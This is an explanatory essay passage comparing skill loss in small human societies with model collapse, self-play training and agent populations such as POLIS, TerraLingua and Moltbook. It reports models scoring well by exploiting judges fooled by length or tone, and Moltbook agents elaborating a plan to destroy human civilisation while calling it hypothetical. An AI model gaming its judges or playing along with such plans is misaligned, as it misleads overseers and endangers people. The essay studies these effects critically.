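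An invented example shows how these two effects combine. A skill with an α/β of 10 when people practise it only occasionally would need about 12,400 learners, so a society of 5,000 would lose it. If that society were divided into ten crafts of 500 people each, and full-time training lowered the ratio to 6, the skill would need only about 227 learners, and 500 specialists could keep it going. If the population then fell to 1,000, each craft would have only 100 people and the skill would decline. An easier skill that everyone practises, with a ratio of 7, would survive because it needs only 616 learners.

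*Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* reaches a similar conclusion with a different model and applies it to the Norse settlement in Greenland. Norse farmers arrived in 986, numbered several thousand at most, and disappeared near the end of the fifteenth century, after their contact with other Norse populations had declined. The paper suggests that the settlement may have been too small to maintain its specialised skills on its own, while the Inuit, who had less division of labour, were perhaps better able to survive in small groups. It offers this as a possible new explanation for the collapse, alongside the many already proposed.

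### Knowledge that guides invention

Henrich's learners improve on their teachers mostly through lucky errors and occasional experiments. Real inventors also know something about the things they work with. In *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution*, Yaman, Tian and Lindström (2025) tested how much this knowledge matters. They use "semantic knowledge" to mean what people know about the properties and uses of things, such as that sharp stones cut and plant fibres bind. People can have this knowledge without understanding why it is true.

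Their experiment had 1,243 participants, who tried to create new items by combining ones they already had and could use any they created in later attempts. Some participants saw pictures of familiar things such as stones and branches, while others saw the same items as abstract symbols. Some worked alone and some in groups that could learn from one another. Participants who saw only symbols did no better than chance, even when they could learn from others. Those who recognised the objects concentrated on plausible combinations and succeeded more often.

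Yaman and colleagues also simulated populations over many generations. Each individual could remember which items had worked together and use that to guess what else might work. For example, an individual that had combined red paint with a log might try combining blue paint with a log. Individuals could also copy successful combinations from the best performer. Offspring inherited their parent's general knowledge of the items but had to find or copy the specific combinations themselves.

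Populations that used both semantic knowledge and social learning discovered roughly twice as many items as those that used social learning alone. Each new discovery improved their guesses about what to try next. Populations without semantic knowledge got stuck as the number of possible combinations grew.

The human experiment probably favoured people who used what they already knew, since stones and branches combined in ways that made sense in the real world. Such knowledge can mislead people when a new material behaves unexpectedly. But the results suggest that Henrich's model leaves out something important. People who know what to try should find improvements more often than people who rely on luck, so a smaller group might be able to maintain a given skill.

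People learn much of this knowledge from one another, so a society can lose it too. The experiment measured discovery rather than loss, but if a community stopped working with bone, its members might gradually forget how bone splits, bends and wears. They would then find it harder to reinvent the tools they had given up.

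## What happens when models learn from the output of models

Each generation of people has to learn skills from the last, and imperfect copying can lose part of them each time. AI systems can avoid this loss by copying a model's weights exactly. But a copy has only the original's knowledge, so AI systems would have to train a new model to get a better one. Without people to write new training text, more and more of it would come from older models. Like an apprentice with an imperfect teacher, the new model could then lose part of what the older ones had learned.

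### A bell curve that learns from itself

A bell curve is about the simplest model that can learn from its own output. It has only two numbers to learn, the average and the standard deviation, which measures how far the values spread. Suppose heights in a town follow a bell curve with an average of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. A researcher measures 100 people and fits a curve to their heights. She then uses the curve to generate 100 invented heights, fits a new curve to those, and repeats the process, so every curve after the first is fitted only to heights that the previous one generated.

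A common way to fit the curve is to choose the variance that makes the sample most probable. This is the maximum-likelihood estimate:

s² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here n is the sample size and x̄ is the sample's own average. The estimate tends to be slightly too small, because the values in a sample lie closer to their own average than to the true one. On average, it is 1 − 1/n times the variance of the curve that produced the sample. After t generations:

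expected variance = (1 − 1/n)ᵗ × original variance

With samples of 100, each generation loses 1% of the variance on average. After 100 generations about 37% is left, which gives a standard deviation of about 6 cm. In the original town, about one person in 740 is taller than 200 cm. On the narrower curve, with the same average, about one in three million would be. The share of people within 5 cm of the average would rise from 38% to 59%. The average also drifts at random, typically by about 8 cm over 100 generations.

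Statisticians can correct the variance estimate by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. The variance then no longer shrinks when averaged over many repetitions of the experiment. However, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proved that with a fixed sample size, the variance in a single repetition still falls to zero in the long run, with probability 1. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a rise doesn't fully reverse a fall of the same percentage. For example, a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the original variance. The average stays up because a few repetitions have a very large variance, while the variance in most of the others shrinks.

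If the researcher instead doubled the sample size every generation, from 100 to 200 to 400, the expected variance would settle at about 98% of the original, even with the uncorrected estimate. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites a paper that gives an exact criterion for avoiding collapse in the bell-curve case even as real data vanishes. Collapse is therefore not mathematically certain for every procedure, though doubling soon requires very large samples.

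### Why rare cases disappear first

The same thing can happen to facts and phrases. Suppose a model writes 1,000 sentences for its successor. If a fact belongs in one sentence out of 1,000 on average, the chance that it appears in none of them is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a fact that belongs in one sentence out of 100, the chance is only about 0.004%. A successor that learns only from those sentences cannot recover a missing fact or pass it on. Small communities can lose skills by accident in much the same way.

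If this process continued for long enough, only one item would remain. Shumailov and colleagues show that each item's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share, so a phrase that began with 5% of the total has a 95% chance of disappearing. They call the loss of rare cases early model collapse. In late model collapse, the output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data.

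Rare cases can matter a lot. A power plant's records might contain 10,000 reports of normal operation for each report of a particular dangerous fault. A model that had lost the information about this fault would still describe the plant correctly almost all the time.

### The language-model experiments

Shumailov and colleagues also tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of text from Wikipedia. They then split the collection into blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and used the model to generate a continuation of each block, which produced an artificial collection of the same size. They trained the next model on this artificial text, trained the one after it on that model's output, and continued for nine generations. They ran the experiment five times.

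Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. On real Wikipedia text, OPT-125m's perplexity was 115 before the extra training and 34 after training on the real collection. Later models, trained only on generated text, had perplexities 20 to 28 points higher. They were clearly worse than the first model but still much better than OPT-125m before the extra training. Their output became less varied, concentrating on passages to which the first model assigned high probability, but it also contained errors that the first model would never have produced.

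In a second version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, and performance fell only slightly.

The result is historical evidence about a very small model and an unusually severe procedure. The models also wrote their text by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so probably removed rare phrases faster than random sampling would have. But *SynthSentry* (2026) lists studies that also found collapse in image generators and in models that write code, and cites one that treats it as cultural evolution in a population of models.

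### Replacing the old data or adding to it

The experiment did the most damage when each new collection of data replaced the old one. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) argues that this replacement caused the problem. If developers keep the original data and add each new batch to it, the error no longer grows without limit.

Their mathematical result concerns linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship, such as how a pump's energy use rises with its speed. Let v be the expected squared error of a model that has learned from the original data. If each generation trains only on the previous one's output, it adds another v, so the error after k generations is:

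replace: k × v

If the batches are equal in size and developers keep all of them, batch k makes up only 1/k of the data. Its random error then moves the fitted line only 1/k as far, which adds v/k² to the squared error:

accumulate: v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²), which is always less than (π²/6) × v, or about 1.64v

After 100 generations, the error is 100v if developers replace the data and about 1.63v if they accumulate it. By then the original data make up only 1% of the total, but most of the rest came from models that were still close to the truth. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) cites later work claiming that the same limit holds for all models.

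Adding to old data is also closer to what developers do. Vu and colleagues looked at three well-documented families of models, Llama, GPT and Phi, and found evidence that their developers reuse old data and collect more. If developers kept everything, the hundredth generation would have to train on 100 times as much data as the first. Vu and colleagues therefore assume that each update uses a limited selection of old and new data.

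Other researchers are less optimistic. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) states that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that keeping the old data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. Diffusion models produce images by gradually removing noise. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that one source of error makes them drift away from the real data even when every round of training includes fresh real samples. Many of the optimistic proofs concern simpler models, such as the linear, Gaussian and kernel models listed in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026).

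Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues distinguish error that grows without limit from a loss of variety and from the amplification of earlier models' quirks. An error of 1.64v stays bounded, but it is still 64% higher than the error from training once on real data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) similarly notes that accumulated synthetic data can leave a model worse than one trained on real data alone. Keeping the archive can therefore stop the decline, but it does not make each generation better than the last.

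### Models that learn from one another

A population of models has more data to learn from than a single series of models, each trained on the output of the last. Vu and colleagues studied a system in which several companies each train a model on shared public data and their own private data. The models then generate text that becomes public, and each company updates its model on a mixture of its original data and the output of all the models. Vu and colleagues worked out the results for linear regression and ran experiments on large language models.

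Each model gained some of what the others had learned from their private data, although no company saw another's data. If one model had been trained on text about turbines and another on text about electrical transformers, each could learn about the other subject from the other model's published text. But the models also became more alike on the tasks they shared.

Their equations include no new human data after the start, so they apply fairly directly to AI without people. Each model's expected result is a weighted combination of what the original data collections would have taught. Learning from each other's output can therefore spread knowledge until every model has some from every collection, but it cannot take the models beyond what the collections contained together.

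### What a verifier adds

So far, each model has learned from whatever the others happened to produce. The outcome changes if something removes the bad output first. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a share p of the time. A verifier accepts a share a of the correct answers and a share b of the wrong ones. Among the answers that pass:

share correct = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The table applies this to a model that starts out right 20% of the time, assuming for simplicity that the next model is right exactly as often as its training examples.

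| Verifier | Accepts correct answers | Accepts wrong answers | Correct after one round | Correct after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact checker | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Good judge | 95% | 5% | 83% | 99% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Judge that prefers a misleading style | 60% | 80% | 16% | 12% |

An imperfect verifier can still produce large improvements, as long as it accepts correct answers more readily than wrong ones. If it accepts wrong answers more readily, the same procedure makes each model worse. The improvement comes from the information that the verifier's verdicts add to the text.

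Selection can also reduce variety. If a model has a 90% chance of solving an algebra problem on each attempt and a 1% chance of solving a geometry problem, eight attempts at each problem will almost always produce a correct algebra answer to learn from, but will produce a correct geometry answer only about 8% of the time. A perfect checker would then give the next model accurate training data with very little geometry in it. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* cites work showing that biased selection can speed up collapse.

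### Working things out and finding things out

Training a model on its own output can give it immediate access to conclusions it could already work out. For example, a model that can divide has what it needs to establish that 2,027 is a prime number, and training on the result would make the answer available without repeating the calculation. But if the model's information about a river ends last year, it cannot work out the river's depth this morning. When a model's output depends on the world only through the model's weights, the output cannot contain more information about the world than the weights do.

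*Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (Song, Seo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that lets a model improve its answers without new information from outside. When the model receives a problem, it first writes five similar ones with solutions, trains briefly on them, and then answers the original. Average accuracy on seven mathematics tests rose by 6.44 percentage points, although nobody checked the solutions. The most likely explanation is that the practice made abilities the model already had easier to use.

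Researchers use "self-improvement" for both kinds of gain. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) requires the process to run repeatedly without continuous human supervision, with each round building on the last, but allows outside verifiers and teacher models. In this survey, the training data can come from existing text, the model itself, or acting on an environment and observing the result. Of these sources, only an environment can supply a fact that nobody has recorded and that does not follow from existing records.

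### Language models that set their own problems

AlphaZero always had an opponent of its own strength, but a language model that practises alone needs suitable problems. Since 2025, several projects have trained models to write them. Absolute Zero and R-Zero each start from a single existing model and use no human-written tasks. Absolute Zero depends on rewards for answers that a program can check, so it suits code and mathematics. R-Zero has no answer key, so it treats the model's most common answer to a problem as correct.

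Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, set out R-Zero's loop, in which one copy of the model acts as Questioner and another as Solver:

1. **Write.** The Questioner writes a batch of problems.
2. **Answer.** The Solver attempts each problem several times. The training program treats the most frequent answer as correct and records the share p̂ of attempts that agree with it.
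3. **Reward the Questioner.** A problem earns 1 − 2|p̂ − ½|, minus a penalty if it closely resembles others in the batch. It earns most when half of the attempts agree and nothing when all of them do.
4. **Select.** The updated Questioner writes more problems, and the program keeps those on which agreement is close to half.
5. **Train the Solver.** The Solver answers the selected problems again, and the program rewards each answer that matches the majority.
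6. **Repeat.** The next round starts from the updated Questioner and Solver.

If four out of eight attempts agree, the problem gets a score of 1 before any penalty. If six agree, it gets 0.5. This keeps the problems hard enough to be useful, but it also favours problems whose majority answer is least certain. Without an outside check, the Solver may learn a majority answer that is wrong.

Wang and colleagues reran both methods on Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with about 4 billion weights. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five training runs.

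| Test | Before | After Absolute Zero | After R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 87.9 | 89.5 | 92.2 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 68.0 | 76.3 | 79.4 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition problems) | 11.0 | 12.2 | 12.6 |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition problems) | 6.4 | 10.4 | 4.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects) | 37.2 | 52.7 | 51.4 |

Most scores rose, though R-Zero did worse than the untrained model on AIME 2025. Some of the improvement may come from learning how to answer test questions at all, since a base model has had little practice following instructions.

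Another comparison makes that explanation more plausible. *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested R-Zero on a larger Qwen base model and on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. The Qwen model's AIME 2025 score rose from 7.2% to 13.3%, but its score on a strict measure of following instructions fell from 43.1% to 37.6%. All seven of the Llama model's scores fell.

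### Self-set problems beyond mathematics

*Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to questions about facts. Its proposer writes questions and answers using a search engine over a copy of the English Wikipedia, and its solver answers the questions using the same search engine. The proposer gets the highest reward when exactly one of the solver's attempts succeeds, and no reward for difficulty when all or none succeed. Across seven sets of questions, a 3-billion-weight model trained this way scored 0.326 on average, almost the same as the 0.327 of a similar agent trained on human-written questions. Without special training, the model scored 0.270 when given retrieved passages.

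Dr. Zero thus needed no human questions, but it still depended on human knowledge, because the model learned to find and combine what people had written in Wikipedia. A saved copy of Wikipedia would still work if people disappeared, but its articles would stop changing. The proposer can also write a wrong or ambiguous answer. The requirement to support each answer with a retrieved passage reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

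G-Zero goes further by using neither a verifier nor a majority vote. A proposer writes a request and a hint, and a generator answers the request with and without the hint. The method then measures how much less likely the generator's unaided answer becomes once it sees the hint:

δ = average of [log p(word | request) − log p(word | request, hint)]

The average is over the words or parts of words in the unaided answer. The proposer earns a reward for a large δ, with deductions for repeated requests and for overlong hints, since it might otherwise pad its hints to raise its score. The generator then learns to prefer its hinted answer to its unaided one. Huang and colleagues train it only on the pairs with smaller values of δ, partly because very large shifts can make training unstable.

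After two rounds, the average score rose from 33.95% to 35.43% for the Qwen model and from 42.77% to 43.90% for the Llama model. The gains were uneven across tests. Qwen's score on AIME 2025 rose from 7.2% to 12.4%, while Llama improved most on AlpacaEval, a test of conversational answers judged by another language model, where its score rose from 24.1% to 27.9%.

G-Zero's weakness is that a false hint can change an answer as much as a true one. Huang and colleagues' mathematical guarantee applies only if the hinted answers are usually better, and δ cannot show whether they are. Two rounds are also too few to show whether small errors would build up.

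### Why the gains run out

The longer runs are less encouraging. Wang and colleagues trained R-Zero for 15 rounds and measured its accuracy on mathematics problems it had not trained on. Accuracy peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15. The share of problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, so it had not merely become less consistent. The average number of different correct methods it found per problem also fell, from 2.6 to about 1.4. The five other runs they compared, which used different training methods, showed a similar rise, plateau and decline.

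Their explanation is that the model runs out of new things to learn from itself. To measure this, they train a small language model on one round's questions and answers, then see how well it predicts the next round's. If L is the average difficulty of prediction, the "learnable information gain" of round t is:

Cₜ = L(round t) − L(round t − 1)

When the new material is harder to predict, it contains patterns that the previous round lacked. When Cₜ is close to zero, the model is mostly repeating itself. If the small model fits the earlier round exactly, Cₜ equals a standard measure of the difference between the two rounds (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) plus the change in how random the material is.

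In the R-Zero run, Cₜ reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked and six rounds before the decline began. Wang and colleagues used a rule of stopping once Cₜ had been low for two rounds. Across the six runs, average accuracy was 46.3% with this rule and 39.0% without it. However, Cₜ measures novelty rather than truth, and a page of random letters would also be hard to predict. A low Cₜ can indicate that useful material is running out, but the measure cannot replace a verifier.

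*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit for a different kind of self-training. By the third round, the smaller of two Qwen mathematics models had gained 3.2 points to reach 40.3, and the larger had gained 5.3 to reach 50.6. Further training helped little and sometimes did harm, which Yu and colleagues attribute to a build-up of wrong answers that the models had treated as correct. The larger of the two Dr. Zero models scored 0.366, 0.372 and 0.360 in successive rounds, while the smaller was still improving slightly in the third. Yue and colleagues found that further rounds brought little or no improvement for either.

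Another reason is that models can find ways to score well without doing better work. Yu and colleagues tested nine models as judges on 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or tone might make the worse answer look better. Without a scoring guide, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was right in 54% of cases and DeepSeek-V3.2 in only 36%, compared with 50% for guessing. A written guide raised both to 75%, and the best judge reached 84%. The comparisons were deliberately misleading, so judges would make fewer errors on ordinary text. But training pushes a model towards whatever its judge wrongly rewards, so misleading answers would become more common.

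Lack of variety is a problem from the start. Yu and colleagues had several models write 1,000 requests each and estimated how many distinct kinds these contained. DeepSeek-V4 produced the equivalent of about 12 kinds, the highest score they report for a model working without examples. When the question-writing model could draw on 175 human-written examples, the figure rose to about 29, more than the 20 in the examples themselves.

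*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) cites a systematic study of what keeps self-play from collapsing. The study found that self-play normally collapses if either the filter on what enters the training data or the link between rewards and reality fails.

### Which conditions could hold without people

Many of the conditions that prevent decay could be met without living people. The table separates conditions that preserve knowledge from those that allow it to grow.

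| Condition | What it makes possible | Whether it could hold without people |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of old weights | Return to an earlier model after a failed update | Yes, while storage and computers work |
| The original data, kept in every training set | Limits on accumulated error | Yes, if the archive survives |
| Varied examples to start from | A wider range of practice problems | Yes, but the examples would be a fixed collection |
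| Exact checkers | Gains in mathematics and programming | Yes for existing kinds of problem |
| Judges that stand in for human preferences | Some gains on open-ended tasks | Only in part, because no new human judgements could correct them |
| New observations | Knowledge of a changing world | Only with working instruments |

AI systems have an advantage over human societies because they can restore earlier versions of themselves. The Inughuit needed migrants to teach them to build kayaks again, but a computer could reload the R-Zero model from round 4 and discard the eleven rounds that followed. Something would first have to detect the decline. A stored exam with known answers could do this for skills that people had already tested, as long as the exam stayed out of the training data. For a new skill, the systems would have to write the exam themselves and find an independent way to check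 its answers.

Further gains would require information from outside the loop. After Wang and colleagues' own method stopped improving, adding selected external problems raised its average on the seven mathematics tests by another 2.1 points. An AI population could get such information from the human archive for a while, or from proof checkers, running programs and physical measurements. With the archive and the checkers but no instruments, it might go on proving theorems and writing better software for years, while its knowledge of its pumps, rivers and power lines would stay as people had last recorded it.

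## What populations of AI agents keep and pass on

Experiments such as R-Zero train one or two copies of a model, but an AI population without people might include millions of agents running at once. In Henrich's model of human societies, large groups keep skills that small ones lose. Whether a larger population would also help AI systems keep skills depends on how they pass on what they know.

### Henrich's formula applied to software

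Henrich wrote his formula for people learning crafts. Applying it to software is a piece of reasoning, not a measured result:

change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The critical number of learners needed to keep a skill is exp(α/β − 0.577), where α is how far a typical learner falls short of the teacher and β is how much learners' results vary. An exact copy of a model's weights doesn't fall short of the original, so α is zero. The critical number is then about 0.56 as long as β is above zero, so a single copy would be enough to keep a skill, whereas 140 Inughuit may have been too few to keep the kayak.

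But exact copies do not vary, so β is zero too, and the formula gives no change however many copies there are. Extra copies protect a skill from being lost when a disk fails, but they don't improve it.

To improve, the agents have to try different things. Each could start from an exact copy of the original and try a change, and the population could keep the best result, or the original if no change was better. The population would then benefit from variation without being harmed by copying errors, provided there was a way to tell which attempt was best.

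The gain from choosing the best of N independent attempts is about β ln N, which is 6.9β for 1,000 attempts and 13.8β for a million. Copies of one model are unlikely to be fully independent. In Yu and colleagues' test, 1,000 requests from one model amounted to only about 12 distinct kinds. If attempts at a hard problem were equally repetitive, 1,000 copies would gain about 2.5β, the same as 12 independent learners. A million copies might do little better unless they had different instructions, tools or experience.

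Agents also lose some of what they pass on when they cannot copy weights. A model with a new design has to learn from data, and if older models wrote the data, it risks model collapse. A computer can copy a note exactly, but the note contains only part of what its writer knew, and a reader may misunderstand it. An agent that learns by watching another can miss things too.

### Generations of learners

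Agents that start with no skills can still gain from watching their predecessors. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) trained successive generations of small reinforcement learning agents. Each new agent began with random weights and could watch the best agent of the previous generation, constantly at first, then less and less, until it had to act alone. It earned rewards only for doing the task, not for imitation.

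In one task, agents had to guess a hidden sequence of digits. In another, they had to visit goals in the right order on a 7 × 7 grid while seeing only the 3 × 3 patch in front of them. In the third, they had to find a short route through a set of cities when some or all of the cities' positions were hidden.

On all three tasks, a series of generations beat a single agent with the same total amount of experience. In the digit task, one handover was enough to beat an agent that had trained for as long as five generations. In the route task, it took two generations to beat the single agent, and later generations added less.

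Part of the advantage came from starting afresh, because an agent that trains for a long time tends to get stuck with what it learned first. Resetting the last two layers of its network also helped, and combining resets with generations worked best.

Cook and colleagues also tested much shorter generations, in which the weights stayed fixed and only the agent's working memory changed. They first taught these agents to learn from others by showing them an artificial expert designed to make errors. In the digit task, an expert that was too accurate led to worse results in later generations, because the agents relied on copying and explored too little. If the expert made too many errors, the agents didn't learn to use what others knew.

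In these experiments, the researchers' program chose the best agent of each generation as the teacher. It could do so because every task had a score.

### A discovery that outlasted the machines

Learners can also choose their own teachers if they can see how well each one has done. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, tested whether groups of people would keep a strategy that a machine had found. AI systems without people would instead have to keep what they had learned from people, but in both cases the learners have to keep a skill after its source has gone.

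The 1,155 participants chose ten moves through a network of links worth between −50 and +400 points. The best strategy was to accept losses early, because only the links that lost points led to the ones worth 400. In the 15 populations made up only of people, one participant out of 600 found this strategy.

Another 15 populations began with five people and three machine players. During the five minutes of practice, the people completed six networks and the machines completed 1,000, which was enough for the machines to find the strategy. Four more generations followed, each with eight people. Each person saw the scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one, and copied that player's recorded moves. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones.

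In the first generation of learners, 90% chose a machine. The strategy survived in every later generation in 9 of the 15 populations, and in the other 6 it spread to people but then disappeared.

The strategy is easy to put into words, yet 40% of the groups lost it within four generations. One reason may be that learners saw only moves. Brinkmann and colleagues asked players to write down their strategy but did not show the descriptions to the learners. AI agents could leave such a description for their successors.

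In a simulation from the same study, machines could give a population a lasting advantage when learners copied the best performer, but not when they copied someone at random. Cox and Adams (2026), in *A Neural Network model of Cultural Evolution*, found something similar with 100 artificial neurons that learned from one another. One neuron began with a solution that was harder to find, and the other 99 with an easier one. When the neurons copied indiscriminately, the one switched to the easier solution. When Cox and Adams gave strong extra influence to teachers close to the harder solution, the other 99 switched to that solution instead. However, Cox and Adams had decided in advance which solution counted as better, and a real population would have to find that out.

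### Agents that check one another

Where no program can score the work, agents could judge each other's. Zhuang (2025), in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, built a system called POLIS in which four different small language models, with 1 to 4 billion weights each, learn together:

1. **Pose.** The system generates problems close to the group's current ability.
2. **Solve.** Each model attempts them separately.
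3. **Check.** A solution survives only if all three of the other models accept it.
4. **Rank.** The models compare the surviving solutions for qualities such as clarity, and the best go into a shared memory.
5. **Learn.** After 1,024 solutions have accumulated, each model trains on them.

The four models' average scores across three mathematics tests and one test of graduate-level science questions rose by between 8.8 and 18.9 percentage points. Much of this gain did not require a group, since the best method for training each model alone did only 2.9 to 6.5 points worse than POLIS.

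Zhuang then removed one part at a time. The table shows the four models' average score, along with their score before any of this training.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 41.5 |
| Full system | 54.8 |
| Without the shared memory | 49.6 |
| Without training on the solutions | 45.5 |
| Without the check by other models | 37.8 |

Without the check, the models ended up worse than they started. A group that passed on everything its members produced would therefore have done better if its members had not learned from one another.

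Mixed groups improved faster than more uniform ones and reached a higher level. This partly supports the idea that copies of one model count as few learners, although Zhuang didn't test large numbers of identical copies. Similar models are also bad at checking one another's answers. Three peers that each have a separate 20% chance of accepting a wrong answer will all accept it only 0.8% of the time, but this rises to 20% if they all make the same mistakes. R-Zero, whose decline Wang and colleagues measured, has this weakness in an extreme form, because all the answers it compares come from one model.

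POLIS worked on problems with clear right answers, where several models can reach the same result independently. The models would find it harder to agree on which of two pump designs would last longer, and their agreement would be weaker evidence that they were right.

### Notes left by agents that die

*TerraLingua* (2026), by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a simulated world with no checker. Agents run by a language model live on a 50 × 50 grid, where they look for food, send messages to nearby agents, give or steal energy, and reproduce. Each dies after 100 steps, or sooner if its energy runs out. Its memory is a text of at most 250 tokens, but it can leave notes on the grid, which other agents can read, change, carry off or destroy. Some notes last indefinitely.

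Every run began with 20 agents and lasted 3,000 steps unless the population died out first. The researchers ran each version of the world five times. In one version, agents could write notes but not see existing ones.

| Version | Notes written per agent | Average length of run, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.31 | 1,671 |
| Agents cannot read notes | 3.29 | 2,251 |
| Instructions give only the physical rules | 2.33 | 1,590 |
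| Agents remember 20 steps instead of one | 2.84 | 755 |
| Plentiful food, and memory of 20 steps | 3.70 | 419 |
| Instructions encourage creativity | 9.62 | 108 |

Agents that could read earlier notes wrote more of their own and often built on what they found. In one run, records of first meetings led to proposals for cooperation, then to a formal procedure for sharing energy, and finally to a detailed master plan. The longest chains of notes averaged 175 links in the standard version but stayed short when agents could not read earlier notes.

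Populations that could not read notes lasted about 580 steps longer than those that could. If the notes had mainly contained useful knowledge about staying alive, the populations that could read them should have lasted longer. The researchers suggest that agents with no notes to read had less to think about. The problem was more obvious for the agents told to be creative, which wrote a great deal but neglected to find food or reproduce. The 580-step gap could also be partly due to chance, because each version was run only five times and results differed widely between runs.

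The number of notes is a poor measure of knowledge, because a greeting adds as much to the count as a map does. Many notes gave the location of food and would mislead readers once the food was gone. Some notes helped, such as path markers that later agents used to navigate and gather food.

The novelty scores are a limited measure of quality because they reflect how much a note differed from earlier ones, not whether it was true or useful. The agents ran on a DeepSeek model, and Anthropic's Claude models judged how new each note was and which earlier notes it drew on. On a scale from 0 to 5, most notes scored 0 for novelty, but one saying "Hello, I'm alive!" scored 5 because it was among the first.

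A more direct test of whether the notes are useful to later agents would be to put new agents into a world full of old notes and see whether they live longer than agents that start with none.

### Moltbook

*TerraLingua* began each run with 20 agents. Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote much as people do on Reddit, opened in late January 2026 and soon had more than two million registered agents.

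*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) looked for signs that the agents were influencing one another. The average content of a day's posts soon stabilized, but individual posts remained as varied as before, and phrases kept entering and leaving use. Agents hardly adjusted their writing in response to votes or to the agents they talked with. No agent remained influential for long, and the community had no shared memory of its important members or posts. Li and colleagues suggest that an agent's writing depended mainly on its underlying model or first instructions.

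N in Henrich's formula counts only those who learn from one another, so it would be tiny on Moltbook despite the millions of accounts. Many of those accounts were also inactive. For *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) collected 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from the first 12 days and found only 34,905 agents that had written a post. Most comments replied directly to a post instead of continuing a discussion, and the median post received its first comment within 34 seconds.

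It is also unclear how much of this the agents did by themselves. Li and colleagues describe a platform without human users, but Brach and colleagues cite an analysis that found activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe. This suggests that people triggered many of the posts. Moltbook is therefore better evidence of what happens when many people's agents share a website than of how agents would behave without people.

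Brach and colleagues also tested what a model would learn from these posts. They further trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on Moltbook posts, and other copies of it on the same amount of Reddit text. Before this training, the model answered 36.6% of the questions correctly on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness.

| Amount of further training | After Moltbook | After Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 23.1% | 20.9% |
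| Medium | 21.2% | 21.3% |
| High | 18.7% | 21.4% |

With the most training, truthfulness fell by about half, and Moltbook posts lowered it slightly more than Reddit posts did. With the least training, Reddit posts lowered it more. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from training on forum posts, whether agents or people wrote them. A population of agents would need to choose its training text carefully, just as developers need to when they use text written by people.

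### Whether values survive in isolation

Developers also train models to follow human values, for example by refusing to help with violence. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that an isolated society of agents that keeps training itself must gradually lose this safety training.

They compare how the agents behave with how they should behave by human standards. If π(z) is the ideal probability of an output z and Pₜ(z) is its actual probability in round t, the distance from the ideal is:

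D = Σ π(z) log [π(z) / Pₜ(z)]

As a made-up example, suppose agents should refuse 90% of a certain kind of request. D is zero if they refuse 90%, about 0.37 if they refuse half, and about 1.76 if they refuse only 10%.

Wang and colleagues argue that D grows in much the same way that rare facts disappear in model collapse. A rare kind of refusal may be missing from the sample of recent output on which the agents train. They assume that each time this happens, the agents become slightly less likely to produce that refusal, so it is even less likely to appear in the next sample. Unsafe behaviour may take its place, or the agents may be left with only a few of the safe responses they once had.

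They conclude that no society of agents can be isolated, keep improving itself and remain as safe as it was. Their mathematics proves only that, without outside input, the agents' information about human standards cannot increase. It could stay the same, as it does when a computer copies a model exactly. The decline depends on the assumption about fading, and on safe behaviours first becoming rare. A society that added saved safety examples to every round of training would not fit the theory, and it could do this without any living people.

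Wang and colleagues also tested two small closed systems built from Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. The first followed the design of Dr. Zero, in which one agent writes questions for another. In the second, agents discussed set topics and saved lessons from their experience to a memory. Wang and colleagues report that safety eroded in these systems, as they had predicted.

Their other evidence comes from Moltbook. Agents there adopted Crustafarianism, an invented religion about lobsters, and wrote scriptures for it. In a discussion about destroying human civilisation, some agents added details to the plan, calling it academic or hypothetical. These examples show that agents may go along with a post when they should object. They are weak evidence for the theory, because Moltbook was not isolated from people and taking part in a discussion does not change a model's weights. They are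 also in some tension with the finding that Moltbook's agents hardly influenced one another, though perhaps an agent plays along with a post and then goes back to its usual subjects.

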